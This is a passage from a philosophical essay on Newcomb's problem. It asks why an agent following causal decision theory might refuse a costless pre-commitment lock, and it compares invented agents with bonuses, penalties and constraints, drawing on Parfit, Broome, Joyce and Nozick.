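An agent could also count its gains without regard to their size. The negotiator in *Two-boxing is irrational* is a little like this, because he wants only to beat what his rival would have made, so a $3 million deal is no better to him than a $2 million one. An agent that counted gains this way, and ignored those it passed up, would be indifferent to the lock, because it could take one gain tonight by accepting or one tomorrow by declining. If the same lock covered two separate Newcomb problems, the agent would refuse it, because declining would bring two gains of $1,000 and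 accepting would bring only one, of $1,958,000.

An agent that values the sum of its causal gains can increase that sum by making its alternatives worse, because the size of each gain depends on the alternative. Such an agent would welcome a machine that burned its savings unless the agent pressed a button each morning. Every press would count as a gain equal to its savings, though the agent would never become any richer. Someone who says they value causal gains probably doesn't mean that they value this sum.

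### A bonus for taking the money

The bonus agent wants money but also wants to be the one who takes the extra $1,000. Let the bonus be worth b dollars to it. If it declines the lock, it will certainly take both boxes tomorrow and collect the bonus, so it compares:

Accept: 990,000

Decline: 11,000 + b

The agent refuses the lock if the bonus b is greater than $979,000. A smaller bonus only reduces the amount it would pay for the lock. With a bonus of $500,000, for instance, it would pay up to $479,000. The threshold is lower if the predictor is less reliable. If she is right only 51% of the time, the lock is worth $19,000 to an agent that wants only money, so an agent with any bonus above $19,000 would refuse it.

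Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes aims with a similar structure. If two people each want their backs to stop itching, they do better by scratching each other's backs. But if they are contortionists and each ultimately wants to scratch his own back, they do worse that way. Parfit also imagines a theory that gives each person the aim that he himself advance his interests. Others can help him with this aim but can't achieve it for him.

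The bonus agent has an aim of this kind. If whoever offers the lock adds $1,000 in cash to make up for the contents of the clear box, accepting is worth $991,000. The agent still refuses if its bonus is above $980,000, because it values the act of taking the money, which the cash doesn't replace.

The bonus must apply to the $1,000 at the boxes but not to the gain from the lock. If the agent received the same bonus, b, for every gain it took by choice, it would earn b tonight by accepting the lock or tomorrow by declining it. Accepting would then be worth 990,000 + b and declining 11,000 + b, so the agent would accept however large b was. A bonus that grew with the size of the gain would favour the lock even more.

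An agent could have reason to treat the two gains differently if it took special satisfaction in gains that are certain. The $1,000 at the boxes is certain, but accepting the lock is a gamble, because a locked agent leaves with nothing if the predictor errs. The agent would therefore place extra value on the gain at the boxes but not on the gain from the lock. With a perfect predictor, however, the lock would bring a certain gain of $999,000 and the same special satisfaction, so the agent would accept it.

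### A penalty for leaving money behind

The penalty agent gets no special satisfaction from taking the $1,000, but it hates leaving the money behind. Let p be the penalty, in dollars, for knowingly passing up a guaranteed gain. At the boxes, this agent behaves like the bonus agent, because both have an extra reason to take the clear box. The two agents respond differently to the offer made the night before.

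If the penalty agent accepts the lock, it will have nothing to decide at the boxes. It therefore can't knowingly pass up a gain, and it never incurs the penalty:

Accept the lock: 990,000

Decline the lock: 11,000

It accepts whatever the size of p. Now suppose that someone instead offers it, free of charge, the pill that changes its decision rule. If it accepts, it will knowingly leave the clear box tomorrow:

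Accept the pill: 990,000 − p

Decline the pill: 11,000

If p is greater than $979,000, the agent refuses the pill but accepts the lock, even though both bring the same money and lead it to take the same boxes. This holds even if the pill would remove the later self's distaste for leaving money behind, because the agent decides tonight by its current values, and those count the later self's conduct as a loss.

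This result also depends on what the penalty covers. If it covers every gain the agent passes up, including uncertain ones, the agent also incurs it by declining the pill. The agent then compares 990,000 − p with 11,000 − p and accepts the pill. So a general dislike of passing up gains doesn't make the agent refuse either offer.

An agent might instead object to what the pill would do to its mind. *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification* describes a mother who will pay for her child's lunch if the child becomes so repelled by eating animals that it turns vegetarian. The child declines because it would rather keep eating meat than get a free lunch. The essay then mentions a different kind of objection. Its author would not want to want to kill people, even if God promised to prevent any outward attempt.

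An agent could be attached in this way to its own readiness to take causal gains. It would mind the pill even if someone promised to take away the money in the clear box before the agent could leave it there. But it might happily accept the lock, which would leave its character unchanged.

### A constraint against arranging to forgo a gain

The constraint agent refuses both the lock and the pill because accepting either would mean arranging to forgo a gain. It would still refuse if the opaque box could hold a billion dollars.

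No finite penalty has this effect. If the possible prize is M dollars, the lock is worth 0.98M − 1,000 to an agent that wants only money. An agent that put a $1 billion penalty on accepting the lock would therefore still accept it once M was above about $1.02 billion. With an infinite penalty, any act with the slightest chance of leading to a violation would have an expected utility of minus infinity, so CDT could not rank one such act above another. The agent could avoid this problem by comparing its acts for violations first and considering money only to break ties.

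Moral philosophers have long argued about constraints like this. Scheffler (1985) defines an agent-centred restriction, roughly, as one that it is sometimes wrong to violate even when doing so would reduce the total number of violations and have no other morally relevant consequences. Nozick similarly thought, according to course notes from Pomona College, that people treat rights as side-constraints on what they may do rather than as goals to achieve as fully as possible. On this view, an innocent person's rights limit what a sheriff may do, even if violating them would maximise utility.

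The constraint agent needs a very specific constraint. Suppose it followed the simpler rule "never pass up a gain". Declining the lock tonight would break that rule by passing up $979,000, while accepting would not break it, since the agent would have no choice to make tomorrow. An agent that followed both rules would have no permissible option.

The constraint agent must therefore think it worse to arrange the loss of a later $1,000 than to lose $979,000 by its present choice. It might see the lock as a betrayal of its later self, because the lock removes the later self's better option. But the later self would probably receive $1 million, so it might not see the lock as much of a betrayal.

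### Promoting and honouring

The summing agent and the constraint agent also differ in how they respond to what they value. An agent *promotes* a value when it acts to bring about as much of it as possible. It *honours* a value when it conforms its own conduct to it, even if less of the value results. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, uses respect as an example. One person might try to increase respect overall, while another simply treats people respectfully.

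The two ways of valuing local causal gains recommend different choices when an agent can forgo one gain now to secure two later. Such a case must be constructed carefully. If leaving $1,000 on a table today caused the agent to receive $1,000 on each of two later days, leaving it would have the better effects, so an agent who left it would still be taking the local causal gain.

Suppose instead that leaving the $1,000 will cause two later emergencies. In each, the agent can save $2,000 of its own money from a fire or let it burn. If it takes the $1,000 now, there will be no fires. Either way the agent keeps its savings, so leaving the money makes it $1,000 poorer. But its gains add up differently:

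Take the money: 1,000

Leave the money: −1,000 + 2,000 + 2,000 = 3,000

An agent that promotes local gains leaves the money so that it can rescue its savings twice, while one that honours them takes the money because that is the gain available now. The agent that values money also takes it.

An agent committed to taking the gain in front of it accepts the lock, because the gain available tonight is the $979,000 from accepting. The constraint agent refuses only because it honours the rule against arranging to forgo a gain.

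Honouring can perhaps be redescribed as a kind of promoting. Pettit argues that a person who honours respect is in effect promoting their own delivery of respect, which is an *agent-relative* good, one defined by reference to the person pursuing it. Douglas Portmore similarly argues that agent-centred restrictions fit more plausibly into a theory that promotes agent-relative goods than into one built on side-constraints. If they are right, the constraint agent can treat its constraint as one of its values, alongside money.

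But an agent-relative value may still allow someone to violate a constraint now to prevent more violations of her own later. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (2019) considers someone who could kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. A constraint that only gives each agent a special concern with her own killings doesn't settle what she should do, because all the killings would be hers. The paper defends a constraint that is relative to the time of action as well as to the agent. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One’s Own Rights Violations* (2021) argues the opposite, that a person has a duty to violate some rights now if she must do so to stop herself from violating more later.

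The constraint agent faces a version of the same problem. Suppose it knows that if it refuses a lock tonight, a persuasive salesman will get it to accept five next week. If it aims to arrange the loss of as few gains as possible over its life, it accepts the lock tonight. If its constraint concerns only what it does now, it refuses, even though it expects to accept five later. So an agent that refuses on every occasion needs a constraint that is relative to time as well as to the agent.

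### Caring only about immediate results

The immediate-payoff agent has no reason to refuse a free lock, even though it looks like the best example of an agent that cares only about the next $1,000. Neither accepting nor declining yields anything at once, so it is indifferent. It refuses if the lock costs $1 and accepts if someone pays it $1 to do so. It would also accept $1 tonight to hand over the contents of both boxes tomorrow.

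The immediate-payoff agent could not refuse for the original agent's reason, which is to keep tomorrow's gain, because it has no interest in tomorrow. It also doesn't care about local causal gains as such, since these include an act's delayed effects. An agent that cared only about the local causal gain of its present act would accept the lock.

The immediate-payoff agent's aims are limited to what happens at once. This is different from following what Parfit calls the *present-aim theory*, according to which each person has most reason to do what will best achieve his present aims. The theory counts only aims the person has now, but those aims can concern the distant future. Someone whose aim tonight is to be rich tomorrow therefore has every reason, on this theory, to accept the lock tonight.

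The two do share a possible defence. Parfit observes that following one's present aims at each moment can mean achieving less over time. His example is his own untidiness. Being tidy now always seems a waste of energy, but never being tidy makes him less successful at every later time. He denies that the present-aim theory therefore fails in its own terms, because it is about what people have reason to do at each time, not about success over a lifetime. The immediate-payoff agent could likewise point out that it got the most it could at every moment, which was all it wanted.

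A closer analogue is Proximus, in Parfit's *Rationality and Time* (1984), who cares more about the near future simply because it is near, even though he knows the facts and thinks clearly. Parfit suggests that this kind of concern falls most steeply in the immediate future, which explains why people abandon their resolutions. In March, a person may prefer a large reward in June to a small one in May, but by the end of April he prefers the small one.

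The immediate-payoff agent is an extreme case because it has no concern for anything after the present. A milder agent gives tomorrow's money some weight w between 0 and 1. If the lock costs c dollars tonight, accepting it is better by 979,000w − c, so the agent turns down a $100 lock only if w is below about 1/9,790. In Parfit's illustration, concern falls by half over a year, so ordinary impatience is much too weak to explain a refusal overnight. An agent with any concern for tomorrow accepts a free lock, because the million and the thousand would arrive at the same time.

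Whether it is irrational to care only about the present depends on the version of the present-aim theory. On the simplest version, what a person has reason to do depends on the aims he actually has. On another, it depends on the aims he would have if he knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Parfit prefers a third, the *critical* version, on which some aims are irrational in themselves. He imagines a man who cares about pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild discomfort on a Wednesday. A critic could say that the immediate-payoff agent draws an equally arbitrary line between now and a minute from now.

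The critic would need to show that timing is different from other things that people reasonably take into account. The argument that a pain is no less painful for being further away in time would count equally against people who care more about their own pain, since, as Parfit replies, a pain is also no less painful for being someone else's. The critic can still claim that time matters less than personal identity does, but needs a further argument for it.

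The bonus agent may be less vulnerable to this sort of criticism. Parfit doesn't think a desire is irrational just because it is peculiar, and he calls Thomas Nagel's imagined wish for parsley on the moon "an excellent whim". Wanting to take $1,000 from a clear box could be a whim too, though its cost of $979,000 makes it harder to admire.

### Which agents refuse

The price of an offer matters to some of these agents, while others care whether it takes away the later choice:

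| Agent | Free lock | Lock costing $100 | Free pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summing | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Bonus, for certain gains only | Refuses if b is above $979,000 | Refuses if b is above $978,900 | Refuses if b is above $979,000 |
| Penalty, for certain gains only | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses if p is above $979,000 |
| Constraint | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Immediate-payoff | Indifferent | Refuses | Indifferent |

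Only the constraint agent and a bonus agent with a very large bonus refuse the free lock. Both give the $1,000 at the boxes a special status that they don't give the much larger gain from accepting the lock. The bonus agent values the act of taking the $1,000, while the constraint agent objects to arranging to lose it.

Valuing causal gains in general can't explain why an agent refuses the lock, because accepting the lock is the best way to satisfy that value. If the agent says it refuses because it values the causal gain at each choice, it has to explain why that doesn't include tonight's choice about whether to accept the lock.

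## Whether the local-gain agent is a causal decision theorist

The bonus agent and the constraint agent both follow CDT by definition, and both refuse the free lock. Someone who saw either agent turn down $979,000 might doubt that it follows CDT. Perhaps no agent with such values could meaningfully be said to follow CDT. Or perhaps the agent follows some other rule, and the bonus or constraint is an invention that makes its refusal fit CDT.

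### A theory that accepts any values

In Meacham's formula for expected utility, EDT and CDT weight the same utilities by different probabilities. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes the utilities as a function that assigns a number to every possible world, and he places no limits on which features of a world can raise its number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard and William Harper's early version of CDT, from 1978, is similar. It distinguishes an act's value as news from its usefulness in attaining goals, but bases both on the same assessment of how desirable each fully specified outcome is.

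The bonus agent easily counts as a causal decision theorist. If its bonus for taking the $1,000 by its own choice is above $979,000, declining the lock has the higher causal expected utility, so the agent would violate CDT by accepting.

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) explains this tolerance by saying that decision theory concerns instrumental rationality and so doesn't evaluate ultimate aims. He compares the decision theorist to a pharmacist, who finds out what a drug does but doesn't decide what counts as a disease or a cure.

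Philosophers call a similar view of preferences *Humean*, after David Hume. In Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), a Humean is someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, including some that involve means and ends. If a person prefers the result of act A to the result of act B, and has no intrinsic preference between the acts, it is irrational to prefer B. The bonus agent can decline the lock without violating this condition. Declining leads to its taking the $1,000 tomorrow, which it wants for its own sake, so it prefers the result of declining.

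The constraint agent is harder to classify as a causal decision theorist, because no finite penalty can represent its constraint. It can still use causal probabilities, first to identify the acts that might arrange to forgo a gain, and then to compare the money from the others. It therefore considers only what its acts would cause, as a causal decision theorist does, but it doesn't maximise expected utility.

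### Valuing gains and valuing obedience

A critic can reply that CDT is advice about how to bring about good outcomes. On this view, causal gains are only a way of comparing means, so an agent that values them for their own sake no longer uses CDT for its purpose.

Something like this happens to people. A woman might start a household budget to save money and come to love keeping it. If her bank then offered a free service that would do the work for her and save her more, she might turn it down. Her sums would still be correct, and it would be odd to deny that she keeps a budget, but she would now also be keeping it because she loves doing so, and would save less as a result.

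The criticism succeeds against an agent that cares only about obeying CDT. Such an agent assigns a utility of 1 to doing what CDT recommends and 0 to doing anything else. If CDT recommends declining the lock, declining is worth 1 and accepting is worth 0, so CDT does recommend declining. The same reasoning supports accepting if CDT recommends accepting. CDT can't guide this agent, because it can guide only agents that rank outcomes on some basis other than obedience to CDT.

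The bonus agent, by contrast, wants to take the $1,000, and it might want this even if it had never heard of CDT. It assigns utilities to outcomes, and each outcome includes what it does at the boxes.

If an outcome included only what comes after the act, as the critic could insist, CDT would exclude many ordinary values and so apply to very few people. A runner wants to win the race, not merely to own the medal, and someone who enjoys dancing doesn't dance for the sake of what happens afterwards.

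"Causal decision theorist" can also mean a person who believes that CDT is the correct theory of rational choice. The bonus agent needn't be one in this sense, just as someone can speak grammatically without holding any view about grammar. Nor does believing in CDT give a philosopher a reason to share the bonus agent's love of taking the $1,000. She may value the money only for what it will buy, and find that love bizarre.

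### The one-boxer who follows CDT

We know that an agent follows CDT if we define it that way, but we have to infer a real agent's decision rule, and its choices are poor evidence of which rule it follows.

A person who takes only the opaque box may follow EDT and value money. Or, like the agent who refuses to take a friend's stolen $1,000, she may follow CDT and care about leaving the clear box behind. If leaving it is worth more than $1,000 to her, that outweighs the local causal gain of two-boxing. An observer who sees only this choice can't tell which explanation is right.

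A follower of EDT will also two-box if it has the bonus agent's values and the bonus for taking the $1,000 by choice is large enough. One-boxing is worth $990,000 to it and two-boxing is worth $11,000 plus the bonus, so it takes both boxes if the bonus is above $979,000. It also refuses the free lock above that figure, just as the bonus agent does under CDT.

With a bonus of $1,000,000, the agent therefore makes both of the original agent's choices under either theory. It still refuses if its rule is changed from CDT to EDT, but the CDT agent accepts if the bonus is removed. So this version of the agent refuses because of the bonus rather than because it follows CDT.

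Redescription can go much further than a fixed bonus. To turn a money-valuing EDT agent into a CDT agent, one can add to the value of each act whatever separates its evidential expected utility from its causal one. If the agent thinks that the million is as likely to be there as not, the additions are:

| Act | Causal figure | Evidential figure | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $500,000 | $990,000 | +$490,000 |
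| Two-boxing | $501,000 | $11,000 | −$490,000 |

A CDT agent with these additions ranks the acts just as EDT does. We could redescribe every EDT agent as a CDT agent by making such additions in every problem, and a similar method would turn CDT agents into EDT agents. If such redescriptions were always acceptable, calling someone a causal decision theorist would be uninformative.

The simple versions fail if an agent's utilities must stay the same from one problem to the next. Suppose that leaving the clear box is worth $2,000 to the CDT one-boxer. She will still leave it if a coin toss, rather than a predictor, decided whether to fill the opaque box. A money-valuing EDT agent will take both boxes in that case, because its choice is no longer evidence about the million. If the predictor is restored but the clear box holds $3,000, the CDT one-boxer will take the clear box too, while the EDT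 agent will leave it.

To keep matching EDT's recommendations, she would need a bonus for leaving the clear box that grew with the box's contents and disappeared when there was no predictor. With a 99% reliable predictor, the bonus would have to exceed the contents when they were worth less than $980,000, but not when they were worth more. With a 60% reliable predictor, that threshold would be $200,000. Nobody could say what she liked about leaving the box without first working out what EDT recommends.

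A defender of the redescription could still say that the agent's utilities never change, because she has one fixed utility function over very finely divided outcomes. Leaving $1,000 behind when she thinks the predictor is 99% reliable would count as a different outcome from leaving it behind when she thinks the predictor is 60% reliable. Answering this defence requires some limit on how finely an agent may divide outcomes.

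### How finely outcomes may be divided

Broome argued for such a limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and Mamou (2018) reconstructs and criticises his argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. The argument concerns a man called Maurice. Offered two options at a time, he chooses staying at home over visiting Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home.

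His preferences seem to run in a circle, which would violate *transitivity*, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Maurice has an answer. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, whereas staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. He therefore recognises two ways of staying at home, and his ranking no longer forms a circle:

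1. Home, when the alternative was Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, when the alternative was mountaineering

Redescription of this kind is often reasonable. In an example from Amartya Sen, only two apples are left, one big and one small. A guest who likes big apples takes the small one because his host will get the other. Any sensible description of what he chose includes his politeness.

Broome worries that everyone could use the same defence. If people may divide outcomes however they like, they can explain away any apparent circle in their preferences, and transitivity places no limit on their preferences. He offers two remedies. The *principle of individuation* treats two outcomes as distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The *requirement of indifference* allows finer divisions, but requires a rational person to value the outcomes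 equally unless some difference between them justifies a preference.

Suppose there is no good reason to prefer taking $1,000 from a box to having someone hand it over. Under the principle of individuation, the two are then the same outcome, so the bonus agent has no separate outcome to attach its bonus to, and it violates CDT when it refuses the lock. Under the requirement of indifference, the outcomes are distinct but the agent ought to value them equally. It is then still a causal decision theorist, because it maximises causal expected utility, but its preference between the two outcomes is irrational.

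There may be a good reason for the preference, and if so, neither remedy rules out the agent. People often care how they get something. A mountaineer who wants to climb to a summit gains little from a helicopter ride to the top, although taking money out of a box is less of an achievement than climbing a mountain. The disguised EDT agent values an abandoned $1,000 by a formula that rises and falls with a predictor's reliability. It is much harder to think of a reason for that, so Broome's limits do rule out this agent.

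But a moderate Humean can't accept either remedy, because both count some preferences as irrational in isolation. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either let people prefer anything in any pattern or give up being Humeans. James Dreier tries to defend them with a different test, which asks whether Maurice really cares about the relation between staying at home and the trip he turned down. One sign that he does would be ranking staying at home after turning down Rome above mountaineering, although he could never face that choice. If he simply hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, they are irrational.

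Mamou objects that this sign is unreliable. He invents Mauricette, who makes the same three choices because going to Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. Her special attitude is toward Rome, so she may not have the preference that Dreier looks for, yet her choices seem just as reasonable as Maurice's. Mamou thinks decision theory assumes that a description of the options includes everything relevant to the agent. In his view, judging the description requires a separate theory, which philosophers have yet to develop.

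Even without that theory, the bonus agent can offer better evidence than Maurice can. In a choice it can actually face, it refuses a lock that comes with $1,000 in cash, which shows that it treats taking the money differently from receiving it.

### What representation theorems fix

One might try to use a *representation theorem* to work out what an agent values from its preferences. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) describe the usual form of these theorems in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. If an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, there is a probability function and a utility function whose expected utilities rank the options as the agent does. The probability function is unique, and the utility function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

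The conditions matter for agents that care about how they obtain things. Gibbard based a theorem for CDT on Leonard Savage's work. Savage's theorem relies on *constant acts*, each of which would produce the same outcome whatever the state of the world. For the bonus agent, one outcome is taking the $1,000 by its own choice. A constant act for this outcome would have to produce it even in a state where the lock was already on the box. The agent may reasonably regard such an act as impossible and have no preferences about it.

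Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, tries to avoid using such acts. His theorem starts with two rankings, one of how likely the agent thinks various things are under various suppositions, and the other of how desirable it thinks they are under those suppositions. For example, an agent might judge that the million is less likely to be there supposing it takes both boxes than supposing it takes one.

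Joyce assumes, among other things, that:

- Both rankings are transitive, and they are complete, so the agent can compare any two items.
- The agent can always divide a possibility into less probable ones.
- Supposing something changes the agent's beliefs but not its basic desires, so a fully specified outcome is equally desirable under every supposition.
- The two rankings cohere, which means that the probabilities implied by the agent's preferences don't conflict with its judgements of likelihood.

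No real agent has complete rankings, and Joyce thinks a full account should eventually drop the assumption that agents do. He treats completeness as a requirement that an agent could extend its incomplete rankings to complete ones without becoming incoherent.

From these and some more technical conditions, Joyce derives a unique set of probabilities under suppositions, and utilities that are unique up to the choice of zero point and unit. The utilities attach to combinations of an act and a state, so the act is part of the outcome. His conditions therefore don't exclude the bonus agent's values.

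They also make it possible to tell the CDT one-boxer from the EDT agent she resembles. The rankings cover fully specified outcomes, including these two:

- The million is in the opaque box and the agent takes both boxes.
- The million is in the opaque box and the agent takes only that one.

A money-valuing agent prefers the first outcome by $1,000, whichever decision theory it follows. The CDT one-boxer, who values leaving the clear box at more than $1,000, prefers the second. Neither outcome leaves any uncertainty about the million, so the difference in preference can come only from the agents' values.

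But we can't tell from the theorem which decision rule an agent follows. Joyce obtains EDT from it by requiring the likelihoods to behave like ordinary conditional probabilities, and CDT by requiring them to track the agent's causal beliefs. He concludes that the two theories disagree about the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate its acts, rather than offering rival accounts of value. The same person can make both kinds of supposition. She can judge that the million is 99% likely if she in fact leaves the clear box, while denying that leaving it would affect whether the million is there. The decision rule she follows depends on which of these judgements she acts on.

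Joyce also does not derive beliefs from preferences alone. He thinks it is a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to laws of rational desire, so his theorem requires a likelihood ranking as well as a preference ranking. An observer who has only a record of choices lacks the likelihood ranking.

Meacham and Weisberg doubt that even a complete set of preferences would reveal what an agent believes and desires. In their example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain act would do so, but he keeps choosing acts that keep her safe. The usual kind of representation theorem still assigns him the beliefs and utilities he had before the blow. They add that one can represent a cash machine as a human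 bank teller with a tireless work ethic even though it isn't one.

They also discuss shoppers who would cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Perhaps these shoppers love a bargain so much that they are maximising expected utility. But if we count every habit and bias as part of utility, then utility is just whatever is left of preference once belief is taken out, and it is trivial to say that people maximise it.

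The same doubt applies to the local-gain agent's bonus. The agent may really want to take the $1,000 itself, or it may have miscalculated the value of the lock and somebody may have invented the bonus afterwards to explain its refusal. On the constructivist reading that Thoma describes, an observer would have only the pattern of preferences as evidence, and the two cases could be hard to tell apart. Meacham and Weisberg would look for psychological evidence beyond the choices, such as whether the agent feels it has missed something when $1,000 arrives by post.

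### Nozick's symbolic utility

So far the bonus has had to enter the theory as part of an outcome. Nozick suggested another way to include what an act means to an agent. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he proposed that agents maximise *decision-value*, a weighted sum of an act's causal, evidential and symbolic utility:

DV(A) = w₁ × causal EU(A) + w₂ × evidential EU(A) + w₃ × symbolic utility(A)

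Symbolic utility comes from what an act stands for. Someone trying to give up smoking may refuse one cigarette because smoking it would stand for giving in, even though one cigarette does almost no harm.

The first two weights reflect uncertainty about the theories. *Evolution in Action*, Reason's review of the book, explains that Nozick thinks nobody can be fully confident in either solution to Newcomb's problem, so a rational agent borrows something from each. He supports this by varying the amount in the clear box. Many two-boxers hesitate if it holds only $1, and many one-boxers hesitate if it holds $900,000. Neither theory explains both reactions. A CDT agent that values money takes both boxes even for $1, while an EDT agent facing a 99% reliable predictor leaves the clear box if it holds less than $980,000.

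We can infer someone's weights from the point at which they switch. If symbolic utility plays no part and the other two weights add up to 1, the agent takes one box as long as the clear box holds less than w₂ × $980,000. Someone who switches at $490,000 gives the two theories equal weight. In the standard problem, with $1,000 in the clear box, an evidential weight of just over 0.1% is enough to favor one-boxing. Anyone who shares Nozick's doubts and still takes both boxes must therefore be remarkably confident in CDT, or two-boxing must symbolize something she values.

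On the night before the prediction, the lock is worth $979,000 under both CDT and EDT to an agent that knows it will two-box. Suppose that declining the lock also symbolizes something worth s dollars to the agent, perhaps its independence. If the agent gives equal weight to causal, evidential and symbolic utility, it declines when s is above $1,958,000, because the lock's advantage counts twice, once under each theory, and the symbolic utility counts once.

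It is less clear whether this agent differs from the money-valuing CDT agent in its values or in its rule. Nozick regards symbolism as a further kind of connection between acts and what people value, alongside causing and indicating, which makes it part of the rule. But if the evidential weight is zero, dividing the formula by the causal weight gives causal expected utility plus w₃/w₁ times the symbolic utility. This ranks acts the same way as CDT with a bonus of that size, so in this case Nozick's formula and the bonus agent's utilities represent the same preferences.

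Nozick's version has the advantage of making the weight on an act's meaning explicit, so a critic can ask why it is so large. When the meaning is part of an outcome, it is easier to overlook what the agent gives up for it. However, an agent that gives any weight to evidential utility isn't a causal decision theorist, because no fixed value for the act will imitate that weight in every problem.

### A parallel in moral philosophy

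Moral philosophers have debated a similar redescription, called *consequentializing*. Consequentialism holds, roughly, that what a person ought to do depends on how good the outcomes of her acts would be. Other theories forbid some acts even when they have good results, such as breaking a promise when doing so would stop two other people from breaking theirs.

Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, gives a method for turning these theories into forms of consequentialism. The method ranks outcomes by whatever the original theory treats as relevant to right and wrong. In the promise case, an outcome in which the agent herself breaks her word ranks worse, from her position, than one in which two others break theirs, so she produces the best outcome by keeping her promise. Portmore argues that the method works for every plausible theory. Dreier similarly claims that each plausible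 moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act.

Hurley argues in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* that the recipe fails even for Kantian ethics and Aristotelian virtue ethics. If the ranking leaves out something relevant under these theories, its verdicts no longer match theirs, and if it includes everything relevant, the result isn't a substantive form of consequentialism.

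In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017), Schroeder says a more important question is whether anyone should redescribe a theory in this way, assuming it is possible. The answer may depend on why they do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three types of consequentializing with different motives, and notes that many objections apply to only some of them.

The instruction to produce the best outcome closely parallels the decision rule in decision theory, and the ranking of outcomes parallels the utilities.

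Matching verdicts, however, don't show that two theories explain an act in the same way. A consequentializer who holds that killing one person to save five has the worse outcome can't say that the outcome is worse because the killing is wrong, since on her theory the wrongness has to come from the outcome. Likewise, someone who redescribes an EDT agent as a CDT agent can't say that the agent values leaving the clear box because EDT recommends leaving it, since EDT would then explain the choice and the supposed value would add nothing.

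Redescription is also harder to justify in decision theory. A moral theorist who proposes a new ranking of outcomes can defend it by argument, because it is a claim about what is good. CDT takes an agent's utilities as given, so saying that a one-boxer loves leaving money behind is a claim about what she values, and she may truthfully deny it.

### A preference for causal decision theory

People arguing about CDT sometimes suspect each other of having the local-gain agent's attitude. In an online exchange about AI design, for example, one person defended the proposal to build a CDT agent and let it find its own replacement. A critic suggested that the defender might just "have a preference for CDT".

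If this means that he valued CDT for its own sake, the rest of the exchange counts against it. He was content for the agent to stop running CDT as soon as it found something better. He said that he would defect against his twin in a prisoner's dilemma, because he believed that nothing he did could change what his twin's reasoning would produce, but that he would rather be someone who didn't defect. He would also like to become devout if he learned that somebody would save the world on condition that he did. An agent as attached to causal gains as the constraint agent would have been less willing to give them up.

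The critic may have meant something narrower. He had conceded that the defender's argument was sound for anyone concerned only with causal effects on the future. That concern could be a value, since a person might not care what happens in parts of the universe that she can't influence. But she might also care a great deal and believe that she can do nothing about them. We can find out by asking whether she would be glad to learn that distant people were flourishing. If she would, she values their welfare, and her decision rule explains why she ignores it when she acts.

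The same suspicion appears in *Why one-box?*, a forum discussion in which one participant replaces the million dollars with the life of the two-boxer's daughter. He asks why the two-boxer would care about making a winning decision when being a winning kind of agent is what saves the girl. The person who started the discussion answers on the two-boxer's behalf that she can no longer control what kind of agent she was when the prediction was made. He wonders whether the two camps just have different goals. Another participant replies that the disagreement isn't just verbal, because two-boxers think that someone who faced the problem should really take both boxes.

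Greene describes the difference in mission more exactly. An experimenter who wants to know what causes people to leave rich can vary the act while holding the prediction fixed, and she will find that two-boxing adds $1,000. Or she can vary the decision theory people follow and let the predictor respond to it, and she will find that people whose theories recommend one-boxing leave with far more money. Greene thinks this choice of what to vary best explains the disagreement about Newcomb's problem. Both experiments measure success in dollars, or in daughters saved, so people can disagree about what to vary without disagreeing about what is valuable.

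A CDT agent that values money can take both boxes without any hidden preference for two-boxing, because it evaluates the acts with different probabilities from those EDT uses. It can seem to have such a preference because it would be delighted to learn that it was about to take one box, yet it takes both. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of lecture notes, points out that defenders of CDT must deny that rational agents always choose an act at least as desirable as the alternatives. A critic who assumes that everyone chooses as EDT recommends can explain the agent's choice only by adding an attraction to two-boxing worth more than $979,000.

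The agent that refuses the lock cannot use that defence, because CDT and EDT assign the same value to an early lock. If this agent wants only money, neither theory can explain why it gives up $979,000.

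## Cases that separate a rule from a value

A different decision rule could explain the refusal. Suppose an agent, the *restricted agent*, values only money and follows CDT in ordinary choices, but never applies the causal calculation to bindings or to changes in its own character. When someone offers it the lock, it leaves "accept" off its list of options and chooses the best remaining one, which is to decline. Like the five agents described earlier, this agent is invented, and the arithmetic about it isn't taken from any source.

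The restricted agent agrees that a locked agent can expect $990,000 and a free one $11,000, and it would rather have the $990,000. It stays free because it never treats the lock as something it could choose. Similarly, someone short of money who would like to pay less rent may go through all her expenses without thinking of asking her landlord to lower it.

Whether this agent follows CDT depends on what counts as an option. CDT ranks options, but its usual formulas take the list of options as given. Schwarz, in a paper on what an agent's options are, thinks the question is much harder than people often assume. If the options are all the things an agent could do if it tried, the restricted agent violates CDT every time it declines the lock, but if they are only the things it considers, it complies. The first reading seems better, because on the second an agent could satisfy CDT by never considering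 more than one option.

The constraint agent from earlier also refuses the free lock, as does the bonus agent if its bonus is above $979,000. Suppose the bonus is $1,000,000. The bonus agent then refuses because of its values and the restricted agent because of its rule, while the constraint agent's refusal could be described either way. Changing the offer can help tell the three agents apart.

### Raising the prize

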